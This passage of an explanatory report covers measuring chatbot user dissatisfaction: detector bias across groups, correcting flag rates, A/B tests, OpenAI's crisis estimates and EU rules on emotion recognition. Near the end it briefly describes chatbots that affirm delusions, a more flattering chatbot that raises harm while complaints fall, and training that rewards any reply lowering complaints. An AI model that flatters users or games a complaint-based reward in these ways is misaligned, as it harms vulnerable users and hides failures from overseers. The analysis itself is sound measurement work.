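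Audits have also found dialect differences in large language models, which are trained on far more dialect text than those smaller classifiers were. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, asked three language models to judge the toxicity of text in 60 varieties from ten language groups. The models' judgments varied with dialect, though their agreement with humans was weaker than their consistency across dialects. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models text in African American English and in Standard American English and asked about the person who wrote it. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, even when the two texts had the same meaning.

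Neither audit tested for dissatisfaction, and models have changed a good deal since 2024, but the second suggests a cheap test. A company can ask speakers of a dialect to reword real complaints and expressions of thanks as they would naturally put them, then check whether the detector's labels change.

### Swearing and complaining in other languages

The swear words in the leaked Claude Code keyword list are all English, so a developer who swears in German will hardly ever trigger it, and a chart by country would understate frustration in Germany.

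Swearing is harder to interpret when people write to a chatbot in a second language. Dewaele (2004), in *The Emotional Force of Swearwords and Taboo Words in the Speech of Multilinguals*, analyzed questionnaires from 1,039 multilingual people. They rated swear words as most forceful in their first language and weaker in each language they had learned later. People who had learned a language only in class also felt its swear words less strongly than people who had learned it at least partly in daily life. Someone who swears in English as a third language may therefore be only mildly annoyed. Others may avoid swearing even when they are annoyed, because they can't judge how strong the words are.

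Customs about complaining also vary between cultures. Liu and McClure (2001) found in *Recognizing cross-cultural differences in consumer complaint behavior and intentions* that dissatisfied consumers in South Korea were less likely than those in the United States to complain to the seller and more likely to act privately, for example by warning friends. A detector that uses only what users tell the chatbot would have lower recall for people who behave this way. But the study concerned human sellers, and the difference may be smaller here because users have less reason to be tactful with a chatbot.

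A YouGov survey of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries, reported by KTVZ, found that 43 percent regularly say "please" or "thank you" to AI tools. About 18 percent always do and 17 percent never do. Khaleej Times' *'Please, ChatGPT'* (2025) gives the highest national figure, 55.5 percent in the United Arab Emirates, followed by Mexico and India. For many people this seems to be habit. When Talker Research asked polite users in the United States why they did it, 68 percent chose "it's just my way". A missing "please" could be a sign of dissatisfaction in someone who always writes it, but it means little from someone who never does.

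### Self-reports vary too

Users' own answers are the best available labels, but they don't mean the same thing for everyone either. People have different habits in using a rating scale, called response styles, whatever they are rating. Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995), in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales Among East Asian and North American Students*, found that Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the middle of a scale more often than American and Canadian students, while the Americans chose the ends more often than the other three groups. Users who avoid the ends of a scale will look less satisfied than they are if a company counts only five-star ratings as satisfied, and more satisfied than they are if it counts only one-star ratings as dissatisfied. A yes-or-no question removes the middle of the scale, but some people tend to answer "yes" whatever the question.

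One remedy is to have everyone rate the same thing. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people in China and Mexico to rate how much say they had in government, and then to rate invented people in short descriptions on the same scale. Chinese respondents reported having more say than Mexicans did, but they had less when each person's answer was compared with their ratings of the invented people. A chatbot company could show a sample of users in each country the same short conversation, such as the one with the €250 letter, and ask how satisfied the person in it should be. If one country's users give that conversation three stars and another's give it four, a one-star gap in the same direction between their own ratings may not reflect any difference in satisfaction.

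### Sex, age and state

Searchable's analysis of American chats also broke its results down by group. Men used 33 percent more derogatory language than women, according to NEWStalk 870, and 葉 reports that users aged 35 to 44 swore more than those aged 18 to 24. Nevada had the highest rate of any state, 22.7 derogatory words per 10,000 compared with 19.1 nationally. New Jersey had the lowest, about half of Nevada's.

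Higher rates of swearing among men and Nevadans don't necessarily mean that chatbots serve them badly. In Talker Research's survey, 34 percent of men and 20 percent of women said it was fine to be rude or swear at AI, and millennials were more likely than older generations to describe themselves as polite to it. Those attitudes could produce different amounts of swearing even if every user were equally satisfied.

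Frequency of use is another problem, especially for surveys that ask whether someone has ever insulted a chatbot. heise online's *Men insult AI bots* reports a German survey of 1,005 people in which 9 percent of men and 3 percent of women said they had done so. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026) reports that similar shares of men and women in the United States now use chatbots, but men use them more often. If the same is true in Germany, men have had more opportunities to insult one. In the earlier example of people who send 400 messages, doubling that number would raise the share who had insulted a chatbot at least once from 33 to 55 percent. Searchable's count per 10,000 words avoids this error, which may be one reason its gap between men and women is so much smaller. But the count doesn't show what the men were using the chatbots for, and debugging probably provokes more swearing than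 asking for a recipe.

The state rankings look even less like measurements of mood. People in Nevada and New Jersey can use the same chatbots, so the answers probably aren't twice as annoying in one state as in the other. The rankings also change with the source. New Jersey 101.5 reports a survey by the language-learning company Preply that ranked New Jersey fourth among the states rudest to AI, partly because 39 percent of respondents there don't say "please" and "thank you" to it. Both rankings could be correct if people in New Jersey are often impolite to chatbots but rarely swear at them. Outside chatbots, Iowa came first in an analysis of Reddit comments, according to FOX 26 Houston's *That's bull$#!+*. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Baltimore led American cities in profane posts on X.

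None of this proves that the groups are equally satisfied. Men might get worse answers, perhaps because they ask for harder things. Searchable's word counts don't show how often satisfied people in each group swear, so we can't use them to tell whether a group swears more out of dissatisfaction or out of habit.

### Habituation

The same person's manner can also change over time. Psychologists call it habituation when a response weakens as a stimulus repeats, and something similar could happen to chatbot users in at least three ways. A user who wrote "Could you please fix the login test?" in January may write "fix login test" by June, having noticed that courtesy makes no difference. Another, who used to swear only at serious mistakes, may start typing "wtf" whenever a test fails. A third may stop complaining after months of doing so without effect. Flags would rise for the first two users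 and fall for the third, although none of them has changed their opinion of the product.

Comparing several signals can help to tell these changes apart:

| What happened | Swearing | Corrections, polite or not | Users who say the answers fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot got worse | More | More | More |
| Users grew blunter | More | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Users gave up complaining | Less | Fewer | Unchanged |

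The last column is less dependable than it looks because people's standards can also change. Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, describe patients who rate their lives differently after an illness partly because their idea of a good life has changed. Similarly, a user who has come to expect little from a chatbot might answer "yes, that was what I needed" about something that would have irritated them a year earlier. To check for this, the company could show some users one of their own old conversations and ask the original question again. If their answers have become more generous, some of the improvement in the survey comes from lower standards.

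No published study seems to follow the tone of the same chatbot users for long enough to show how common each kind of habituation is. Anthropic's finding that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new ones comes closest, but it compares different people. Who stays would also affect the comparison. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are unhappy, and over three months half of the unhappy users and a tenth of the others leave. Only 100 of the remaining 820 are unhappy, so the share falls from 20 to 12 percent without anyone becoming happier.

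Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on 73,852 people in the United States who agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations for twelve months. Its main findings are about what people ask and when. A better study could use the same conversations to test whether individual users become blunter, and a short survey of the panel to test whether they also become less satisfied.

### Rudeness as a technique

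Some users are rude because they think it gets them better answers. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) brought the idea a good deal of publicity. Dobariya and Kumar rewrote each of 50 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, science and history in five tones, from very polite to very rude, and gave all 250 prompts to GPT-4o. It answered 80.8 percent of the very polite versions correctly and 84.8 percent of the very rude ones.

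On a 50-question test, four percentage points is two questions. A larger test gives an idea of how easily chance could produce that difference. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) put 570 questions to GPT-4o ten times in each tone. With the very polite wording, accuracy ranged from 87.7 to 89.8 percent between runs of identical prompts, and it would vary more with only 50 questions. Accuracy averaged 88.6 percent when the prompt flattered the model, practically the same as the 88.5 percent for the very polite wording.

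*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) summarizes a contrary result from a comparison of English, Chinese and Japanese prompts. Impolite wording generally lowered accuracy, very polite wording didn't reliably raise it, and the best level of politeness depended on the language. That comparison used older models, and Dobariya and Kumar suggest newer ones may respond differently, but there is little evidence that rudeness improves answers.

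For measurement, what users believe matters more. Users who have read that rudeness helps may begin every request with an insult, while those who have read Searchable's advice may stop insulting a chatbot even when it frustrates them. The first group is fairly easy to find because the insult comes in the opening message, often with the same wording each time because the user pastes it from a template. Excluding opening messages from the count removes many of these false flags and loses little, since the user hasn't yet had an answer to be dissatisfied with. It would miss people who start a new conversation to complain about the last one.

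### Anthropic's policy on abuse

Fear of a penalty can also change how users write. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the ban on sustained, needless cruelty to Claude five weeks before it took effect on 12 November 2026.

Anthropic's rule against abusive or cruel behavior toward Claude is narrow. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* quotes the company as limiting it to "extreme cases" of repeated cruelty with "no discernible purpose". Anthropic also exempts everyday frustration, disagreement, dark creative writing, and testing or research on its models, according to Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*. Anthropic enforces the rule mainly through Claude's ability to end an abusive conversation, introduced in August 2025. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be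 Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026), Anthropic has not set a precise threshold or confirmed whether repeat offenders could lose their accounts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* does list suspension and termination among the general penalties for breaking its rules.

Many people will have seen only a headline about the rule. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reassured readers that they could still tell Claude it had done a terrible job, but NEWStalk 870 told its audience that Anthropic was warning users not to swear and that breaking the rule would get them banned.

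If swearing at Claude fell in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic could use other signs of dissatisfaction to check whether such warnings were the reason. Suppose the share of conversations with swearing dropped from 2.0 to 1.4 percent between September and December, while corrections and the share of surveyed users who said the answers fell short stayed level. The most likely explanation would be that users had become more careful. Anthropic could also check whether the drop began in the weeks of 8 October and 12 November, and whether it also occurred at a chatbot whose rules hadn't changed. Searchable's data end in September 2026, so they could serve as a baseline.

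Ending conversations also directly reduces the number of insulting messages, even if nobody becomes more polite. If Claude closes a conversation after the tenth insult, the user can't type an eleventh there. The number of conversations with at least one insult isn't affected in the same way, so it is safer to track across the change.

The policy also covers companies that use Claude to detect dissatisfaction. It forbids building systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The same section allows tracking that people have agreed to and aggregated or anonymized analysis, as long as these don't serve a forbidden purpose. It is unclear whether a user's judgment that an answer fell short counts as an emotion. A company would be less likely to violate the policy by measuring a monthly rate of dissatisfaction than by keeping an ongoing record of each customer's mood.

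### New models and new tasks

A chatbot's own words can also set off a detector. *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing*, a TechSpot report, describes an analysis by the testing company Vals in which Connor Frank found that models swear "when stuck, and mostly to themselves". If a detector reads the agent's text along with the user's, an upgrade to a model that swears more would add flags even if users wrote the same things as before. Those flags might still help an engineer find stuck agents, but they should have their own label. The sentiment models at Telepathy Labs had a milder form of this problem when they reacted to the system's apologies.

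People's requests also change over time, often on a schedule. In the Rutgers panel, questions about schoolwork climb in late August and fall by half over the winter break. Questions about work peak mid-morning, at about one conversation in nine, and questions about health peak at five or six in the morning, at about one in eight. A company that releases a new version in mid-December and compares the following two weeks with the previous two will be comparing different mixtures of tasks. If students swear more than other users, or homework goes wrong more often, the new version will appear to have made people happier. Comparing with the same weeks of the previous year would account for the school calendar, but the users and the model will have changed since then.

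### What to check, and how often

Before comparing groups, a company has to know who is in them. Logs usually record the user's language and often their country. They rarely record sex, age or dialect, and guessing these from how people write is unreliable and intrusive. A better method is to recruit a panel of users who agree to provide these details and to answer a short question after some of their conversations.

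The first check is then to estimate recall and specificity separately in each group, which takes more labels than estimating them once. The 92 dissatisfied conversations gave recall to within 10 percentage points, but 92 from each of two groups would give the *difference* in recall only to within about 14. Estimating the difference to within 10 points takes about 184 dissatisfied conversations from each group.

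Specificity deserves even more care, because most users are satisfied. The share of conversations flagged in a group is

prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

If 5 percent of users are dissatisfied, a 10-point gap in recall changes the share the detector flags by half a point, while a 1-point gap in specificity changes it by 0.95 points. With labels for 1,000 satisfied conversations per group and a specificity around 90 percent, the company could estimate the difference in specificity to within about 2.6 points. It couldn't then tell whether a two-point gap on the dashboard came from the users or from the detector, so failing to find a significant difference doesn't establish invariance. The company should decide beforehand how large a false gap it can tolerate, and compare the groups only if the whole confidence interval for the false gap falls within that limit.

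A fixed set of perhaps 300 anchor conversations, covering the main languages and tasks, helps detect changes over time. Every quarter, the company runs the current detector on them and has annotators label them again, mixed in with new conversations so that the annotators don't recognize them. Since the text hasn't changed, any change in the results comes from the software or the annotators. The company also needs a fresh sample with users' own answers to detect changes in users, because the anchors contain only what people wrote in the past.

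| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Detector run again on anchor conversations | A changed model or prompt | Any change in users |
| Annotators relabel anchor conversations | Annotators' changing standards | Any change in users |
| New conversations with users' own answers | Users writing differently when equally satisfied | Users judging answers by a new standard |
| The same users in both periods | A changed mix of users | Users who left, and habits that changed |

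Comparing users with themselves, as with message length earlier, removes whatever stays constant about a person, and comparing a group with itself does the same for groups. If dissatisfaction in the invented example doubled from 10 to 20 percent, flags would rise from 1.9 to 2.8 percent in group A and from 5.7 to 8.4 percent in group B. Both are increases of 47 percent, despite the threefold difference in swearing. In percentage points, the increases would still differ threefold, at 0.9 and 2.7. The relative increases match because group B's habit multiplies the chance of a flag. If a habit instead adds a constant number of flags, such as pasting in the same file with "wtf" in a comment every day, subtracting the earlier count from the later one removes its effect.

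If recall or specificity differs between groups, the company may still be able to use some of the signals. Psychologists call a test partially invariant when some of its questions work the same way in every group and others don't. Similarly, if swearing fails the check across languages but repeated requests pass, the company could defensibly compare languages using repeated requests alone. Setting a separate threshold for each group is less attractive, because thresholds that equalize recall will often leave specificity unequal.

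If no signal passes, the company shouldn't publish a ranking of the groups. It can still show each group's trend if the signal's recall and specificity in that group stayed the same over the period. It can also survey a random sample of users in each group.

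## Turning flags into a rate on a dashboard

Companies often want to know what share of conversations across all their users leave the user dissatisfied, and they plot this week by week on a dashboard. The easiest number to plot is the flag rate, the share of conversations that the detector flags. The flag rate can be many times higher than the share of conversations that leave the user dissatisfied.

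One of the GPT-4o detectors at Telepathy Labs had a recall of 96 percent and a specificity of 83 percent on a set of dialogues in which about a third of users were frustrated. Suppose another company has a detector with the same error rates, but users are dissatisfied in only 2 percent of its conversations. The table gives the expected results for 10,000 conversations. In the last column, specificity has fallen to 80 percent.

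| | One-third dissatisfied | 2% dissatisfied | 2% dissatisfied, specificity 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied conversations | 3,333 | 200 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 3,200 | 192 | 192 |
| False flags | 1,133 | 1,666 | 1,960 |
| Flag rate | 43.3% | 18.6% | 21.5% |
| Precision | 74% | 10% | 9% |

At 2 percent prevalence, the dashboard would show 18.6 percent, more than nine times the true rate. About 90 percent of the flagged conversations would come from satisfied users. The detector flags 17 percent of satisfied users' conversations, so the dashboard would show 17 percent even if every user were satisfied.

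### Correcting the flag rate

Medical screening has the same problem. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, pointed out that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how many have the disease, and worked out a correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models used as judges. The correction takes the formula given earlier for the share of conversations flagged in a group and solves it for prevalence, here called the true rate:

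true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The numerator is the observed flag rate minus the 17 percent that the detector would flag if everyone were satisfied. The denominator is the flag rate for dissatisfied conversations minus the rate for satisfied ones, here 96 − 17 = 79 percentage points. For the product with 2 percent prevalence, the result is (0.186 + 0.83 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.83 − 1) = 0.016 / 0.79, or about 2 percent.

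The formula fails if a detector flags satisfied and dissatisfied users equally often, because the denominator is then zero and the flags contain no information about satisfaction. It can also give impossible answers. With the assumed error rates, a flag rate of 15 percent would imply that users were dissatisfied in −2.5 percent of conversations. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues) explains that such a result means the assumed error rates don't fit the data, perhaps because they came from a different population.

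A wrong error rate can also produce a plausible answer, which is more dangerous. Suppose the company updates the model behind its detector, and specificity falls from 83 to 80 percent without anyone noticing. The flag rate rises to 21.5 percent, and the formula, still using 83 percent, gives a corrected rate of 5.7 percent. Dissatisfaction appears to have nearly tripled, even though it hasn't changed.

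As in comparisons between groups, specificity matters more than recall when most users are satisfied, and estimating it precisely takes many labels. Edwards and colleagues give an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3 percent, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4 percent, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval runs from below zero to almost 10 percent. Most of that uncertainty arises because specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

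The Telepathy Labs estimate of specificity came from about 370 calm dialogues. With a sample that size, the interval around the corrected 2 percent would run from below zero to nearly 7 percent, no matter how many conversations the company scored. To narrow it to within 1 point either way, the company would need labels for about 8,300 satisfied conversations. It could estimate the rate with the same precision without the detector, by drawing about 750 conversations at random and finding out which users were dissatisfied.

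Those 750 labels should come from users, because even a few annotator errors would distort the estimate of such a low rate. At a 5 percent response rate, collecting them would take 15,000 invitations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes PPI++, a method that uses the detector's output to adjust the rate found in a labeled sample. With this detector and this prevalence, PPI++ would reduce the number of labels needed by only about 8 percent. A detector like this is much more useful for finding conversations to read than for estimating the rate.

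Detectors with low recall have the opposite problem of understating the rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a language model that checks AI agents for defects, calculates that if such a judge finds a fifth of the defects and raises no false alarms, a reported rate of 10 percent implies a true rate of about 50 percent. The paper also calls a near-zero rate uninformative, which is true if recall is unknown or the sample is small. But a judge known to find a fifth of the defects would almost certainly flag something in 10,000 conversations if even 1 percent of them had defects.

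### Can a biased signal still show a trend?

People often defend crude signals, such as the one behind the Claude Code chart, by arguing that these signals only have to show change. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high can still show that someone has lost weight, and a chart of swearing could likewise show a change in dissatisfaction even if it gets the level wrong.

The defense holds if recall and specificity stay constant. A change in the flag rate then equals the change in the true rate multiplied by (recall + specificity − 1), which is 0.79 for this detector, so the chart moves in the right direction but by too little. If dissatisfaction doubled from 2 to 4 percent, the flag rate would rise from 18.6 to 20.2 percent. The small, unnoticed drop in specificity raised it to 21.5 percent, a larger increase than the doubling would cause.

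The mix of users also has to stay the same. Suppose a release adds appointment booking, and the people who come for it account for a quarter of all conversations. They are as satisfied as everyone else, but they calmly turn down one time slot after another. The detectors at Telepathy Labs tended to mistake such refusals for frustration, so suppose specificity for these users is only 70 percent.

| | Dissatisfied | Flag rate | Share of conversations before | Share of conversations after |
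|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing users | 2% | 18.6% | 100% | 75% |
| New users | 2% | 31.3% | 0% | 25% |
| All users, before | 2% | 18.6% | | |
| All users, after | 2% | 21.8% | | |

The flag rate rises by 3.2 points, and the corrected rate rises from 2 to 6 percent if the company keeps using the old specificity. Someone looking at the chart might well withdraw a release that didn't make any users less satisfied.

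A change in the mix of users can make the overall rate misleading even if the detector is perfect. Suppose beginners are dissatisfied in 6 percent of conversations and experienced users in 2 percent, and a release lowers these rates to 5 and 1.5 percent. If beginners' share of conversations also grows from 10 to 40 percent, the overall rate rises from 2.4 to 2.9 percent, although the product has improved for both groups. The company can correct for this by calculating the later rate with the earlier mix, which gives 1.85 percent. This works only for differences between users that the company has recorded.

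Researchers who use the correction also have to assume that error rates stay constant. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether points made by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The researchers measured the model's errors on comparisons involving AI reviewers, then applied the same error rates to comparisons between two human reviewers. They call this "a plausible but untested assumption". A company makes a similar assumption when it reuses last year's recall and specificity, but that assumption rarely appears on dashboards.

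### Comparing two versions at random

A better way to find out whether a release made users less satisfied is to run the old and new versions at the same time and randomly assign users to them. The two groups will then be similar on average, including in ways nobody has recorded, such as how much they swear. School holidays, headlines about Anthropic's policy on abuse, and changes to the detector's software will affect both groups.

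The company should assign users, rather than conversations, to versions, since someone annoyed by one version may still be annoyed when they next open a chat. It should also keep track of everyone it assigned. Otherwise, a version that drives unhappy users away will seem to have happier users.

Random assignment makes the users comparable, but if the new version changes how people talk, it can also change the detector's error rates. Suppose the new version shows a quick draft and asks what to change. Satisfied users then type more corrections, and the detector wrongly flags some of them, so specificity falls from 83 percent on the old version to 80 percent on the new one. Recall is 96 percent on both.

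| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied | 3% | 2% |
| Flag rate | 19.4% | 21.5% |
| Corrected with the old version's error rates | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Corrected with each version's own error rates | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The flag rate would lead the company to reject the better version, and the usual correction would make the mistake look more convincing. Fiedler found a similar reversal in real data, where two language models graded other models' answers to mathematics and biology exam questions. In biology, recall + specificity − 1 for one of these judges was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same error rates, a comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence.

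The remedy is to measure recall and specificity separately for each version, as Edwards and colleagues recommend for comparisons between groups. Fiedler also advises reporting recall + specificity − 1 for each version, along with the uncertainty in the difference between versions. If the interval for that difference excludes zero, the versions shouldn't share a correction, but they may still need separate ones if it includes zero.

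It may be simpler to ask a random sample of users of each version whether the answers met their needs. This doesn't depend on the detector, but it requires many responses, about 3,800 per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between dissatisfaction rates of 2 and 3 percent.

### OpenAI's estimates of rare crises

Safety teams also publish rates based on conversation logs, and the events they count are far rarer than dissatisfaction. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, gave initial estimates for three kinds of conversation:

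| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide covers more than the user figure because it also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some users fall into more than one category, so adding the rows would count them more than once. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported more than 800 million weekly users. Of 800 million users, 0.07 percent is about 560,000 people and 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million.

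OpenAI warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the figures. It gave the example of testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. At a prevalence of 0.07 percent, a detector with 99 percent recall and 99 percent specificity would have a precision of only 6.5 percent. If the detector wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those errors alone would exceed the whole estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give its system's recall or specificity, so outsiders can't work out a margin of error. The figures are reasonable evidence that a very large number of people may be in trouble, though they are weak evidence of the exact number.

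They are even weaker as a baseline for a trend. OpenAI said that the estimates could change materially as its definitions, methods and users changed, and that later measurements might not be directly comparable. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports that the number of weekly users had grown to more than 900 million. Multiplying that by 0.15 percent gives 1.35 million people, but this assumes that the new users resemble the old ones.

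OpenAI also used more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm to compare two versions of GPT-5. An automated grader rated 91 percent of the new version's replies as meeting OpenAI's standards, compared with 77 percent of the old version's. Using a fixed set of conversations prevents changes in the user population from affecting the comparison, although the grader might still make different errors on the two versions. OpenAI cautioned that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, so 91 percent isn't the share of people in crisis who get a good reply. The standards also leave room for disagreement, since clinicians judging whether replies were desirable agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time.

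Missed cases are harder to spot than false alarms. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that ChatGPT didn't send alerts that parents were supposed to get. A parent who receives no alert can't tell whether their child is safe or the system has missed something. Similarly, a flat line on a safety dashboard could mean that there are no new problems or that the system is missing them.

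### What a complaint chart misses

OpenAI looked for signs of crisis whether or not the user was complaining. A chart of complaints would miss many of the same people, since users can be harmed while content, as in the study of disempowerment in conversations with Claude. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes delusions that can develop when a chatbot affirms someone's grandiose or paranoid ideas, and a person who enjoys that affirmation has no reason to complain. A search for angry messages also isn't designed to find conversations like those of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, and who later died (NPR, *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, 2026).

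Such a chart can even improve while harm increases. Suppose a company makes its chatbot more flattering, with these results per 10,000 conversations:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 100 | 150 |
| User complained | 20 | 15 |
| User was content | 50 | 110 |
| User left without complaining | 30 | 25 |

Complaints about harmful conversations fall by a quarter while the number of harmful conversations rises by half. To notice this, the company would need people to review a random sample of conversations for harm, regardless of the user's mood, with extra samples from topics where harm is more likely.

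Users who leave silently are a problem even for a chart meant only to measure dissatisfaction. If a release makes replies so slow that annoyed users close the window before typing anything else, a text detector has nothing to flag, so the slowdown could lower the flag rate. Plotting the share of conversations that end before the chatbot finishes replying would reveal this particular failure.

### When a signal gets a second use

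Once a company has a flag for every conversation, other departments may want to use it in ways users might not expect or consent to. Miranda Bogen's warning about signals spreading through a product applies here. She told Scientific American that even when the prediction is simple and easy to understand, "how you use that information is a separate governance question". She compared this to older internet platforms, where small behavioral cues came to influence what users saw and how companies categorized them.

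Suppose a sales team asks for a list of "frustrated customers". With the detector from the start of this section, 90 percent of the flagged conversations would come from satisfied users. The list would also get worse as customers had more conversations. If each satisfied conversation has an independent 17 percent chance of a false flag, a customer who is satisfied in all ten of their conversations has an 84 percent chance of being on the list.

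In the European Union, the legal position depends heavily on whether the detector uses text or voice. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data here means personal data derived from someone's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics, such as their face or voice. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply the definition to several cases that resemble the signals in chat logs:

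| What the system analyzes | Based on biometric data? |
|---|---|
| The content, sentiment or style of typed text | No |
| The way someone types, such as their keystrokes | Yes |
| The tone, pitch and volume of a caller's voice | Yes |

The example about text concerns the tone of an article, not a customer's messages. But according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, earlier official guidance also treats inferring emotions from written text as outside the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work and in education. A detector that uses only the words of a chat is therefore very likely outside the definition, though one that also measures how hard or fast someone types may fall within it.

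The Act's list of emotions includes satisfaction, so calling the construct "satisfaction" instead of "emotion" wouldn't help a company that analyzes voices. The draft classes software that gauges callers' satisfaction from their voices as high-risk, even if the company only wants statistics. Companies must also tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition, a requirement that the European Commission says applies from 2 August 2026. Guidelines dated 20 July (European Commission, 2026) extend this requirement to analysis done afterwards, so it would cover old recordings as well as live calls.

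Using a system for a second purpose can change its legal status. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the workplace ban protects workers but not customers. A call center that analyzes callers' voices is running a high-risk system, which is legal if it meets the requirements. If a manager uses the same software on the staff's half of the recordings to see who sounds irritable, that use is prohibited unless it is for medical or safety reasons.

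The guidelines on high-risk systems were still a draft in May, with a final version due by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026). A text detector that falls outside the definition can still be inaccurate, and the company must still comply with data protection law. The Commission's reasons for concern about emotion recognition include the limited reliability of such systems and differences in how people express emotion across cultures and situations. Both reasons apply equally to inferring anger from capital letters.

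### What to print beside the chart

Most of these mistakes are easier to catch if the necessary information appears next to the line on the chart. A company should print:

- the definition of dissatisfaction, and whether the rate is per message, conversation or user
- the raw flag rate, the number of conversations scored, and the corrected rate with its 95 percent interval
- the detector's recall and specificity, the date and number of labels behind each, and whether those labels came from users or annotators
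- a vertical line wherever the detector, the chatbot or the usage policy changed
- the share of new users and the main languages and tasks, with a second line showing the rate for a fixed mix
- the result of the latest random survey, with its response rate
- the uses the company has approved, and a note that the chart does not measure harm

For the product with 2 percent prevalence, the second entry might read: "18.6 percent of 100,000 conversations flagged; corrected estimate 2 percent, 95 percent interval 0 to 7 percent." A manager who saw that interval would know not to treat a fall to 1.5 percent the following month as an improvement.

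## Using dissatisfaction signals to train a model

A dashboard affects a chatbot only when somebody acts on what it shows. Some companies also feed signals from their logs directly into training, so that each new version of the model should produce fewer signs of dissatisfaction than the last. Training adjusts the model to increase a number called the reward signal. A flag becomes part of that signal when each flagged reply lowers it by a point.

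### From a log to a new model

The process repeats four steps:

1. **Detect.** Software examines what the user did after each reply, such as complaining, saying thanks or deleting the code.
2. **Score.** The software converts the reaction into a number, for example −1 for a complaint and 0 for anything else.
3. **Update.** Training adjusts the model so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely and replies like the low-scoring ones less likely.
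4. **Redeploy.** The company releases the new version, and its conversations supply the next round of scores.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give an example of scoring in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Cursor makes a code editor, and its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing a key. In the example, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, or p − 0.25. This is better than showing nothing only if p is above 25 percent.

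Cursor's real reward was more complicated, but it had a similar effect. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both figures are relative to the old model, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model had mostly stopped showing suggestions that users would have rejected, which is an improvement for anyone who finds them distracting.

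Few signals in a chat log are as clear as pressing a key to accept a suggestion. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) scores users' messages with a keyword list. Words like "incorrect" and "redo" contribute −1, and words like "thanks" contribute up to +1. The score changes which memories about a user the agent retrieves, so a mistake affects only that user. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the model itself while people use it. A second language model votes on whether the user's next message reflects well or badly on the previous reply. This relies on the premise that asking again "signals dissatisfaction", which isn't always true.

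Designers disagree on how to score a user who just moves on. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, which explains how Cursor measures the quality of its coding agent, Heule and Katz call moving on to the next feature "a strong signal the agent did its job". *WildReward* (2026) classes "Okay, next question." as neutral, then lets the scoring model adjust the score according to the quality of the assistant's reply. That is more cautious, but the resulting score depends more on the model's rating of the reply than on the user's reaction.

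### Why training is harsher than reporting

Training a model on a dissatisfaction detector's output can make the detector's mistakes worse, because training reinforces any kind of reply that lowers the complaint rate, whether or not it serves the user better. Showing the output on a dashboard doesn't have this effect.

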